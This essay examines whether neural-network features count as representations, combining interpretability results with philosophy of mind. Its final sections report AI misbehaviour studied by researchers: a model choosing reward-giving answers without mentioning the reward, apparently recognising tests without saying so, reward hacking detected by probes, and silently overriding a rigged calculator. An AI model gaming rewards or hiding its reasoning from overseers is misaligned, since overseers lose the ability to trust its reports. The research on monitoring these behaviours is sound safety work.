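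Suppose a component of a random network responds only to the word "Tuesday". The label "Tuesday" is then correct, and the component's activity carries information about the word. That may be enough for a tracking representation by Mendelovici's broad definition. But the network predicts text very badly, and this activity does not help it do anything. Tree rings similarly carry information about a tree's age that the tree does not use. To show that features represent in a more interesting sense, we need evidence that the network uses them.

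A label also depends on which texts the researchers try. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether neuron labels would still fit on gibberish, malicious prompts, or patterns that a network first encounters in the prompt. A label that fits ordinary text might describe only part of what activates a neuron, because nobody has tried the texts that would reveal the rest.

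### Which part is the vehicle?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that tracks more properties than it has neurons stores them as overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. If this is right, a single neuron would not represent anything on its own.

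Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. He helped to find the circuit that first made superposition seem plausible, and now thinks he misread it. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in a recent language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs make sense in light of how they developed. One neuron at first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

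In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test short descriptions of neurons. They report that a language model could use these descriptions to tell passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also find that neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder components.

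Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what makes it fire. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One neuron makes the output "John" more likely both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. The neuron therefore seems to have a single job if we go by its effects, even though it looks like a mixture if we go by its causes. Neander and Millikan disagree about the frog in a similar way, since Neander looks at causes and Millikan at use.

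Other results complicate the case for neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In one family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, so a prediction may depend on very many neurons even if we can understand each one. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, combinations of neurons give better explanations than single neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds that groups of neurons that are active together are better than autoencoder components for changing what a language model writes.

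There may be no single right unit. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. If so, a property's vehicle could be a direction in one part of the network and a neuron in another. Cammarata also says that the 90 per cent figure depends on how we treat weak activations and what we count as one thing. Deciding whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one thing is partly a decision about content, so researchers cannot count the vehicles before asking what they represent. Mace and Roskies made a similar point about the brain.

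In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found one direction that pushes a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how much activity he adds along it. He also found two directions that each produce one behaviour but together produce an unrelated third. So changing a network's behaviour by adding activity along a direction is not enough to show that the direction represents anything. Hewitt found these directions by searching for ones with the desired effects, and the network's ordinary activity may not carry any relevant information along them. He doubts that anyone has a good account of what makes some directions more natural than others. One answer is that a direction is natural if the network's ordinary activity along it carries information that later layers use.

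### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) makes that answer precise. It proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property of the network's input if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. All three requirements are familiar to philosophers, but Harding adds a test for each. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

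A network has to continue the words "The man with the children". The subject, "man", is singular, but the last noun, "children", is plural. We want to know whether the activity in some layer represents the subject's grammatical number.

To test for information, we train a probe to read the subject's number from the activity and then try it on new sentences. As with the horse-detecting animal, the information is H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is now the subject's number and h is the activity. If half of the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's loss measures how far its predictions are from the truth, and on average it cannot be lower than H(Z | h). So if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might itself compute the answer from other information about the sentence.

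To test whether the network uses the information, we change its activity so that probes become uncertain about the subject's number but their answers about everything else barely change. Suppose the network had given "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it was relying on the information about number, the two should now be about equally likely. If it gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, we have changed the tense and not the number. We also have to check that we have not disrupted the information about how the words fit together, since that could also make the network choose the wrong verb.

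The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the network. Suppose the subject is singular, but the network prefers "are" and the probe classifies the subject as plural. We change the activity until the probe classifies the subject as singular, again leaving other properties alone. If the network now prefers "is", the activity had misrepresented the subject's number. If it still prefers "are", the mistake probably arose somewhere else. Harding's example is a network that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it processes "waltzes" as a verb.

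Researchers can only approximate these tests. A probe is a guess about how later layers use the activity, and nobody can try every possible probe. One common method removes whatever a linear probe can detect, but a more complicated probe can sometimes still recover the information, and the method may also disturb other properties. Hewitt's results further complicate these tests by showing that later layers can respond quite differently to different amounts of activity along the same direction. If two properties nearly always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them the activity represents.

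A more basic problem is that a thermostat passes all three tests. The length of its metal strip carries information about the temperature, the heating works badly if we bend the strip at random, and a strip beside a hot lamp gives a wrong reading that we could correct. Harding's criteria exclude the "Tuesday" component, because the random network does nothing with it, but a detector that meets them may still be only a relay, which is Ramsey's objection. To answer him, we have to look at whether a network uses the relations among its states.

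### Counting characters

The best example so far comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. People can see when they are running out of space, but the network receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens. In one prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the network should start a new line. In a matching prompt about element 50, adding a space and "tin" brings the line to 46, so the word fits.

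Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, much like place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Together, the features trace a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream. The average activity for each count from 1 to 150 lies along this curve, with neighbouring counts close together.

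When they removed the activity in this part of the residual stream, the network's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. Without changing the text, they also replaced the activity for its real count with the average activity for other counts. This changed whether the network predicted a line break, so the network uses the count.

The network encodes the width of the line on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A single head may not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several heads that respond at different distances from the edge. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to stereo vision. The network then compares the remaining space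 with the length of the word it is about to produce.

The head works for many widths because the curves for counts and widths have a similar order and spacing. If we scrambled the positions of the counts along their curve, the same rotation would no longer match them with the right widths. This makes the count more than a set of detectors, since a thermostat can still work if we scramble the lengths of its strip. The network also uses its estimate before it has produced the next word or there is any line break to respond to. So there is a good case that the count is a structural representation, although it's less clear that the network can detect when the count is wrong.

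The count can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences, which they call "visual illusions", that interfere with particular attention heads and disrupt how the network tracks position. The error occurs without any damage to the network, just as a striped patch produces false matches in an undamaged V1. Applying Harding's third test in full would mean restoring the correct count during an illusion and checking whether the right prediction returned. The substitution experiment suggests that it would.

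The study also shows that a successful probe can correctly detect information but mislead researchers about the vehicle that carries it. The network records the character count along a curve, which allows a rotation that compares the count with the width and that a straight line would not have allowed. Yet a simple linear probe predicts the count very accurately, which could wrongly suggest that the network uses a straight line.

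### Predicting orbits without forces

A network can predict something very well without the model that a scientist would use. Earlier work had encouraged the opposite hope, especially Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in a board game, whose activity turned out to encode the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried a harder case. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which Newton explained by a force

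F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues give the network a few examples of a new task and see how it extrapolates. Many rules fit a few examples equally well, so the rule that the network's answers follow shows what assumptions training has built into it. The network very accurately predicted where the planets would go, but its predictions of the forces did not fit Newton's law. When the researchers searched for an equation that did fit those predictions, the result made no physical sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with a network about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 20 billion tokens. The paper compares such a network to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits without the laws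 that explain them.

This is good evidence that the network has no useful representation of force, but it isn't evidence that the network has no model at all. Some of its states might mirror the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it, and the network might use those relations to predict the next position. To find out, researchers would have to examine the network's mechanism, as Gurnee and colleagues did. The difference between the two results probably comes largely from the tasks. It is hard to see how a network could break lines correctly at many widths without something like a count, but a network can extend an orbit from earlier positions without working out any forces.

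The missing model matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with assumptions closer to the right model did better at learning new tasks that depend on that model.

### What would make a feature wrong?

Harding leaves it to researchers to say what task a network performs. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, asks where the standard comes from. John points out that interpretability researchers mostly look for activity that correlates with a property, and so face the disjunction problem. If activity that usually occurs for horses also occurs for a cow at night, a researcher may conclude that it stands for several things, when it actually means "horse" and is sometimes wrong. Some of the mixed neurons that Cammarata and others count could likewise represent one thing and sometimes be wrong.

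Steve doubts that a language model is wrong by its own standard when it outputs that the earth is flat. It might be predicting the text perfectly well. Suppose a student writes in a quiz that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a network in training has to predict that answer. Its loss in bits is

−log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gave "Sydney" 0.9, the loss is about 0.15. If it favoured "Canberra" and gave "Sydney" only 0.05, the loss is about 4.3. Now suppose that some feature led the network to predict "Sydney".

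| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A match with what this student is likely to write | Right |
| The world | A match with the actual capital | Wrong |
| The training objective | A contribution to low loss | Successful |

The last row is about success, which is not the same as accuracy. The objective measures only the network's output and does not specify what any internal state should match. John suggests asking what training has optimised a feature to do, as Millikan asks what natural selection preserved the heart for. This works well for the character count. The objective makes predicting line breaks a task, and training presumably produced the count features because they corresponded to the number of characters and so helped with that task. If so, they are wrong when they do not match the number of characters in the input. Shea's theory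 has the same implication.

In the quiz example, this approach suggests that the feature represents the input text rather than the world. A feature that helps to predict what people write may have the content "this writer will say Sydney", which is true. But companies usually train language models further after they learn to predict text. If this training rewards true answers, a feature might survive because it matches the world, and it would then be wrong about Sydney. Harding notes that Mollo and Millière defend a view of this sort, and that it is hard to say which task matters when a network is trained in several stages with different objectives.

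One reader of the dialogue doubted that training puts pressure on any single component. A network might recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a jumble of things, such as horses, submarines and tarantula legs, provided it had enough components in the right arrangement. This is a serious objection for some features, but natural selection also acts on whole animals, and we still say that hearts have a function. If only a combination of neurons helps the network, then only the combination has a function and can be wrong. Such cases will be less common if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one job.

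Another reader points out that if no cow at night ever appeared in the past, nothing selected against responding to one. The reader proposes instead that a response is an error if it will be selected against in the future. Oddly, this would mean that if nobody trains a network again, none of its states could be wrong.

A more useful suggestion is to look at what the network predicts next. If it predicts that the animal in the dark is equally likely to turn out brown or to have black and white patches, its state may well mean "horse or cow". If it confidently predicts that a light will reveal a horse, it has made a mistake. Researchers can test this by tracing the state's effects through later layers. This approach also avoids circular reasoning, at least for language models, because we can compare a predicted token with the actual one without first deciding what anything inside the network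 means.

Two other kinds of apparent error differ from misrepresentation. A component of an autoencoder might respond to raccoons as well as cats because of how researchers trained the autoencoder, even though the network itself can easily tell them apart. And a later layer might correct an earlier layer's mistake, much as later stages of vision suppress false matches in V1. These distinctions may matter to interpretability, because an account of what a feature does on ordinary text may not tell us what the network will do when the feature fires in the wrong circumstances. One reader thinks they don't matter, since researchers only need an account that covers what the network does, and Egan would probably sympathise.

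Engineers choose the training objective, but this does not show that a feature's content is derived, as the drinks machine's is, because training changes the network itself. If an engineer announced that Claude's count features were supposed to count words, the announcement would not make the features wrong. Similarly, experimenters decided when Shea's monkeys got juice, but we do not conclude that the monkeys' brain states have content only because of what the experimenters wanted.

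### Which features qualify?

The answer depends on the kind of feature and on how much researchers know about it.

| Feature | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Component found in a random network | It carries information that the network does not use | Tracks in the weakest sense only |
| Feature with nothing but a good label | The label predicts what activates it | Undecided until someone tests its use |
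| Direction chosen only for its effects | Adding activity along it changes behaviour | A way to control the network, not yet a representation |
| Neuron with a known cause and a matching effect | It carries information that affects the output | A detector |
| Character count | The network uses relations among the states, and the states can be wrong | A structural representation |
| Force in the orbit network | The network's answers do not fit the law | No sign of one |

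Many neurons probably belong with the detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. These results are evidence that neurons carry information and influence behaviour, but a smoke alarm does both too. The "John" neuron may be closer to one of Ward's triggers, since we know only that it makes a particular word more likely.

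The case that the character count represents something is at least as strong as the case for the disparity neurons in V1. The evidence is in one way better, because researchers could change the network's count without changing the text. Anyone who applies the narrower notion of tracking representation to early vision should therefore apply it here too, and Mendelovici can do so without attributing any intentionality to the network. Naturalists who think that structure, use and a history of learning are enough for genuine aboutness face the same choice here as with the clock in a *Lavatera* plant.

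## What representations without intentionality can explain

Mendelovici can accept that V1 neurons track disparity and that features in Claude track the number of characters in a line, while denying that either is about anything. If she is right, scientists already explain a great deal with states that have no intentionality. How much such explanations leave out depends on whether we want to know why an animal succeeds, why things look as they do, why someone acted, or what a language model believes.

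### Successful behaviour

Vision scientists can predict that people may see a striped patch at the wrong depth if something hides its edges, because V1 neurons tuned to several disparities respond to it at once. They can also swap the images that reach the two eyes, which changes the sign of every disparity and should make the near parts of a random-dot figure look far away. The same account covers cups, branches and patterns of dots, because it depends only on the difference between the two images. These explanations rely on what the neurons' activity varies with, how later stages use that activity, and what is usually in front of the eyes, so they don't require the neurons to present a depth to anyone.

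A defender of the two-kinds view can also keep the word "content". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* for the external condition that matters to a system's task and makes sense of the causal interactions among its internal states. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The defender can accept both points, because a state can meet these standards by tracking something.

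In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) lists three weaknesses of explaining a system by its algorithm alone. The explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, it may miss generalisations, and it leaves open why the system acted as it did. Appealing to tracking removes the first two weaknesses, as Shea's robot illustrates. The third is harder to remove, because someone who asks why the system acted may be asking for its reasons.

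Tracking also explains less when there is nothing to track. Someone who spends a summer looking for Bigfoot is not responding to Bigfoot. We could explain the search by the functional role of some inner state, such as its tendency to send the person into forests with a camera, but it is much easier to say that the person is thinking about Bigfoot. The two-kinds view allows this explanation, since these thoughts are often conscious. Early vision rarely raises this difficulty, because even a false match is a response to real patterns.

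### Disparity without perceived depth

What early visual states track helps to explain what we see, even if those states are not about anything. Scientists have changed their minds about how close the connection is. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* (2021) recounts that before 1960 most of them attributed depth perception to high-level, almost cognitive processes. When researchers found disparity-selective neurons in V1, it seemed for a time that depth perception happened there. Most now think it depends on later areas.

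An experiment on monkeys helped separate neural responses to binocular disparity from the conscious perception of depth. In *Responses of primary visual cortical neurons to binocular disparity without depth perception*, Cumming and Parker (1997) tested whether the signals of V1 neurons correspond directly to the conscious perception of stereoscopic depth. They used random-dot stereograms in which each dot had opposite contrast in the two eyes, white in one and black in the other. These "anticorrelated" patterns contain disparities, as ordinary stereograms do, and the V1 neurons responded to them even though people do not usually see depth in such patterns.

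In the simple model of a V1 neuron, the neuron adds a value from each eye and squares the sum. Suppose a white dot has a value of +2 and a black dot −2. At the neuron's preferred disparity, an ordinary stereogram gives (2 + 2)² or (−2 − 2)², which is 16 either way. An anticorrelated one, which pairs each white dot with a black one, always gives (2 − 2)² = 0. If the two images are unrelated, half the pairs give 16 and half give 0, so the average is 8. Relative to this baseline, the ordinary stereogram should therefore raise the neuron's response by 8 and the anticorrelated one should lower it by 8. According to *First- and second-order contributions to depth perception in anti-correlated random dot stereograms* (2018), real V1 neurons show this inversion, but more weakly than the model predicts.

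The experiment depends on people not seeing depth in such patterns. Hibbard, Scott-Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers*, confirmed this for both still and changing patterns. But *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli* (2022) reports that people do see depth in some anticorrelated patterns.

Later stages of vision seem to remove the response to anticorrelated patterns. *Responses to interocular disparity correlation in the human cerebral cortex* (2014) notes that the proportion of neurons that respond to these patterns falls from one visual area to the next. Brain imaging helps connect the monkey recordings with what people report. In *Receptive fields from single-neuron recording and MRI reveal similar information coding* (2025), early visual areas in humans were still tuned to depth in anticorrelated patterns,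 but the response was weaker and less orderly, especially in higher areas. In *MRI Stereoscope* (2022), two later regions, the lateral occipital and intraparietal cortices, responded strongly to ordinary disparities but showed no significant group-level response to anticorrelated ones. *Effects of cortical damage on binocular depth perception* (2016) reports that neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond in line with perceived depth, whereas V1 neurons measure how well small parts of the two images correlate.

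V1 may still matter to what people see. In a "half-matched" stereogram, half of the dots have the same contrast in both eyes and half have opposite contrast. The simple model gives an average of 8, the same as for unrelated images, yet people see depth. Some researchers concluded that the brain must compute this depth differently, perhaps after V1. But *Neurons in Striate Cortex Signal Disparity in Half-Matched Random-Dot Stereograms* found that V1 neurons in monkeys can signal the disparity of these patterns too. A V1 response to disparity is therefore not enough to produce an experience of depth, but it may be an important part of the process.

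### What the theories make of it

The result fits Mendelovici's view, since it is a clear case of tracking in which no depth is present to the person. It does not refute Dretske, who could say that a tracking state must meet further conditions to be an experience, and that the V1 response does not meet them. Searle would describe the whole sequence as neurophysiology. Bourget and Pitt could suppose that the response comes with an unnoticed experience of depth, but these studies give no reason to think so.

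The other theories must specify what the response represents. If a V1 neuron represents depth, as it probably does on Shea's account, a drop in firing might mean that there is no surface at the neuron's preferred depth. The response to an anticorrelated pattern could then be correct, since no ordinary surface looks white to one eye and black to the other. Kriegel's ideal interpreter might instead say that the neuron represents a correlation between the images. Egan can say that the neuron has computed its function correctly and that "depth" is an unhelpful gloss for a scientist who wants to explain why people see no depth in the pattern.

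The result is most difficult for the view that a V1 state gets its content from the experience it helps to cause. An anticorrelated pattern produces no experience of depth, although the neuron's response still varies with disparity. A defender of this view could say that the content comes from the experiences such neurons usually help to cause. The content would then depend on the neuron's normal role, which is what tracking theorists use to explain it.

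In one respect, the two-kinds view can easily explain why V1 activity affects what we see. A tree's rings help explain why a botanist has an accurate thought about the tree's age, even if the rings are not about anything. Likewise, V1 activity can help explain why a cup looks nearer than the wall, because the activity varies with disparity and later areas use it to find the correct match.

This leaves unexplained why activity in those later areas should present a depth to anyone. Mendelovici needs a principle connecting physical activity with particular experiences. The principle might be fairly simple for depth, where the order of perceived distances matches the order of real ones quite well, but colour would be harder if she is right about the mismatch. Naturalists who give V1 content of its own still face this problem. They can describe vision as a process that turns contents about images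 into contents about surfaces, but they must also explain why the person experiences the later contents and not the earlier ones. Denying that V1 states have intentionality therefore makes conscious perception no harder to explain, since both sides have to explain the same step.

### Causes and reasons

Hornsby's passenger, who thinks the bus goes to Westminster, gets on it for a reason. If a loud bang makes the passenger jump and hit the stop button, the bang causes the button to go down, but the passenger does not press it for a reason.

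Suppose a false match makes a cup look 50 centimetres away when it is 60 centimetres away, and someone reaching for it stops short. The match explains where the hand went, but the person's reason for reaching there was that the cup seemed to be there. The match caused them to have this reason but was not itself a reason. Shea could agree, since nobody can reason from a match in V1, whatever it represents.

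Blindsight is more difficult, because the visual state may guide the action without producing an experience. DB had a reason to point, since the experimenters had asked him to guess. If he really had no experience of the light, he had no comparable reason to point left rather than right. But suppose he learned that his guesses were usually correct. He could then rely on them as he might on a thermometer, and he would have a reason to point wherever he felt inclined to. That reason would come from his belief about his guesses, and the visual state would still only have caused the inclination.

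A naturalist may object that tracking states can make an action sensible. If a rat's map shows a shorter route to the left, going left makes sense given the map, even if the map is wrong. This is true, but it makes sense in the same way for a thermostat to turn on the heating when its strip indicates that the room is cold. Acting for a reason seems to require also that the agent be able to weigh the consideration against others and drop it if it turns out to be false. The naturalist can add these abilities to the theory. They are functional, so showing that they require experience would take a further argument.

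Idle beliefs suggest that a state can give someone a reason to act without having intentionality at the time of the action. Suppose the parent from Stratman's example turns down a three o'clock meeting without stopping to think about their daughter. Their reason seems to be that they have to pick her up. On Mendelovici's view, the belief that they have to do so has no intentionality at that moment. She must therefore say either that the parent did not act for that reason or that a state without intentionality can supply a reason. The second answer is much more plausible, and she can explain it by the parent's readiness to accept the belief's content as their own. If so, a V1 match fails to give someone a reason because the person cannot accept it, question it or draw conclusions from it, not because it lacks intentionality.

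If a state can be the subject's reason only when it is about something *for the subject*, in Kriegel's sense of being present in experience, then neither the parent's reason nor the V1 match qualifies. A looser requirement, that the subject could bring the content to mind and reason with it, keeps the parent's reason but excludes the match. Consciousness-first philosophers could still argue that only a conscious being could meet this looser requirement.

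### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to look for propositional attitudes as well as features. Finding a feature for loans and another for a group of people does not show which proposition a network represents about them. It also matters a great deal whether the network treats a proposition, such as that lenders often refuse loans to this group, as a fact or as a goal. Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important goals, judgments and degrees of confidence. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

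The idea comes from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows a human brain that completely, but researchers have nearly complete knowledge of a neural network's structure, parameters and activity, and could combine this with facts about its environment. They would also need a theory of how such facts determine attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Chalmers says that most theories rely on the information a state carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. For goals, use matters most. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

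Existing methods do part of this. In one study that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues disrupted a language model's processing of the words "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the original activity one place at a time to find where doing so brought back the answer "Paris". They then altered the model to answer "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as someone with a false belief would. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The alteration had only some of the effects we would expect from a changed belief.

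Many people deny that AI systems have beliefs, because they think belief requires a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require one. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and aims for a target temperature. This is a reasonable way to proceed with the research, but it makes the claim that a network has a belief-like state very weak. Ramsey would say that the thermostat's bimetallic strip is only a relay. A useful thought log would therefore have to show what role each state plays, such as which conclusions it leads to and which goals it combines with.

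Chalmers would also like a log of reasons, which would record when one attitude plays a substantial part in forming another. A causal link is not enough, because worry about being late can make someone misread a bus timetable without being their reason for the belief they form. To find a reason, researchers would have to show that the first attitude leads to the second because the content of the first supports the second. They could test this by changing the content of the first attitude and checking whether the second changes to match.

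### Turning activity into text

Some researchers read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, but Chalmers notes that this text is often an inaccurate account of what the model is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that more of the processing may now happen outside the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools that examine a model's internal activity and can help with safety work now or within 18 months.

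Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe such a tool. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations, h, into a few short paragraphs of English. Another, shortened copy uses only those paragraphs to produce a new list, ĥ. The researchers train the two together to make ĥ as close to h as possible, and measure their success by

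1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 10 and the tool's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The tools they evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This has already helped researchers find a fault in a model's training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The foreign language appeared in the tool's descriptions well before the model produced a word of it. This led researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of foreign questions paired with untranslated answers. For this purpose, the descriptions only had to track something about the model's activity well enough to suggest where to look.

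Editing the descriptions can also change what a model does. In one test, the user asks for an odd number, but the instructions contain a formula that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even one. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced references to reward with references to penalty in the tool's descriptions, worked out the corresponding change in activity, and applied it to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. They take this as evidence that the tool captures the model's "latent belief" about its situation.

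The test supports a weaker conclusion. Without the formula, the model always gives an odd number as requested, so the edit might have worked by weakening the information about the reward, without making the model treat even numbers as penalised. Asking for any whole number would distinguish these possibilities. The model should favour odd numbers if it now treats even ones as penalised, but should show no such preference if it has only lost the information.

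The same question arises when the tool seems to show that Claude "believed, but did not say," that it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot observe what the model truly believes, so they checked how often signs of such a belief appeared in different settings. The signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when a test was made more realistic, even when the model's own text hardly ever mentioned being tested. This is good evidence that the tool detects something about testing. But it also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. In those cases it may have detected the topic of evaluation instead of the proposition "this is an evaluation", which is the difference Chalmers warns about.

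Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6, statements about a text's general theme were plausible 64 per cent of the time, and those about specific details only 24 per cent. The post also describes an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the tool first learned from deliberately false descriptions. After further training, it scored 0.68 for rebuilding the activity, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained tool, but only 0.7 per cent of its statements were plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one. A larger model might do better, but the result shows that a description can preserve most of the information in a network's activity while being almost entirely false when read as English.

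Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for monitoring a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across several words and checking them by other methods.

### Which claims need more than tracking?

A monitor can be useful even if the activity it detects is not about anything. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The probes can raise an alarm if the signal is reliable. Researchers would need evidence of a more specific state to show that a model *knows* it is cheating.

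| Use or claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Raising an alarm when a model cheats | Activity that reliably accompanies cheating |
| Finding a fault in the training data | A useful hint, followed by an independent check |
| Changing what a model does | A way of altering its activity that has the intended effect |
| "The model believes this is a test", in Chalmers's generalised sense | A state with that proposition as its content, which guides action together with the model's goals |
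| "The model is trying to deceive the user" | A belief-like state that the statement is false, and a goal of making the user accept it |
| "The model believes this is a test", in the sense in which a person consciously thinks so | On a consciousness-first view, experience as well |

The first three uses remain valid even if features only track things. So do the next two claims, if "belief" and "goal" refer to generalised attitudes, although they need much better evidence than a label or a single successful edit. In one case, researchers rigged a calculator to give Opus 4.6 the answer 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the interpretability tool's descriptions referred to deception. But these references appeared only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy, not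 that it had planned to deceive anyone.

Engineers who want to prevent deception can therefore do most of their work without deciding whether a network's states have intentionality. They need to know whether a state would lead the model to mislead people in new situations, and tests of what information the state carries and how the model uses it can help answer that. It is a stronger claim that the model means to deceive someone in the way a person does. On a naturalist theory like Dretske's, better evidence of the same kind might establish this claim. On Mendelovici's theory, evidence about tracking or use could establish it only with the help of a theory that connects such facts with consciousness. Chalmers thinks the gap between those facts and consciousness is much wider than the gap between a network's activity and its generalised attitudes.
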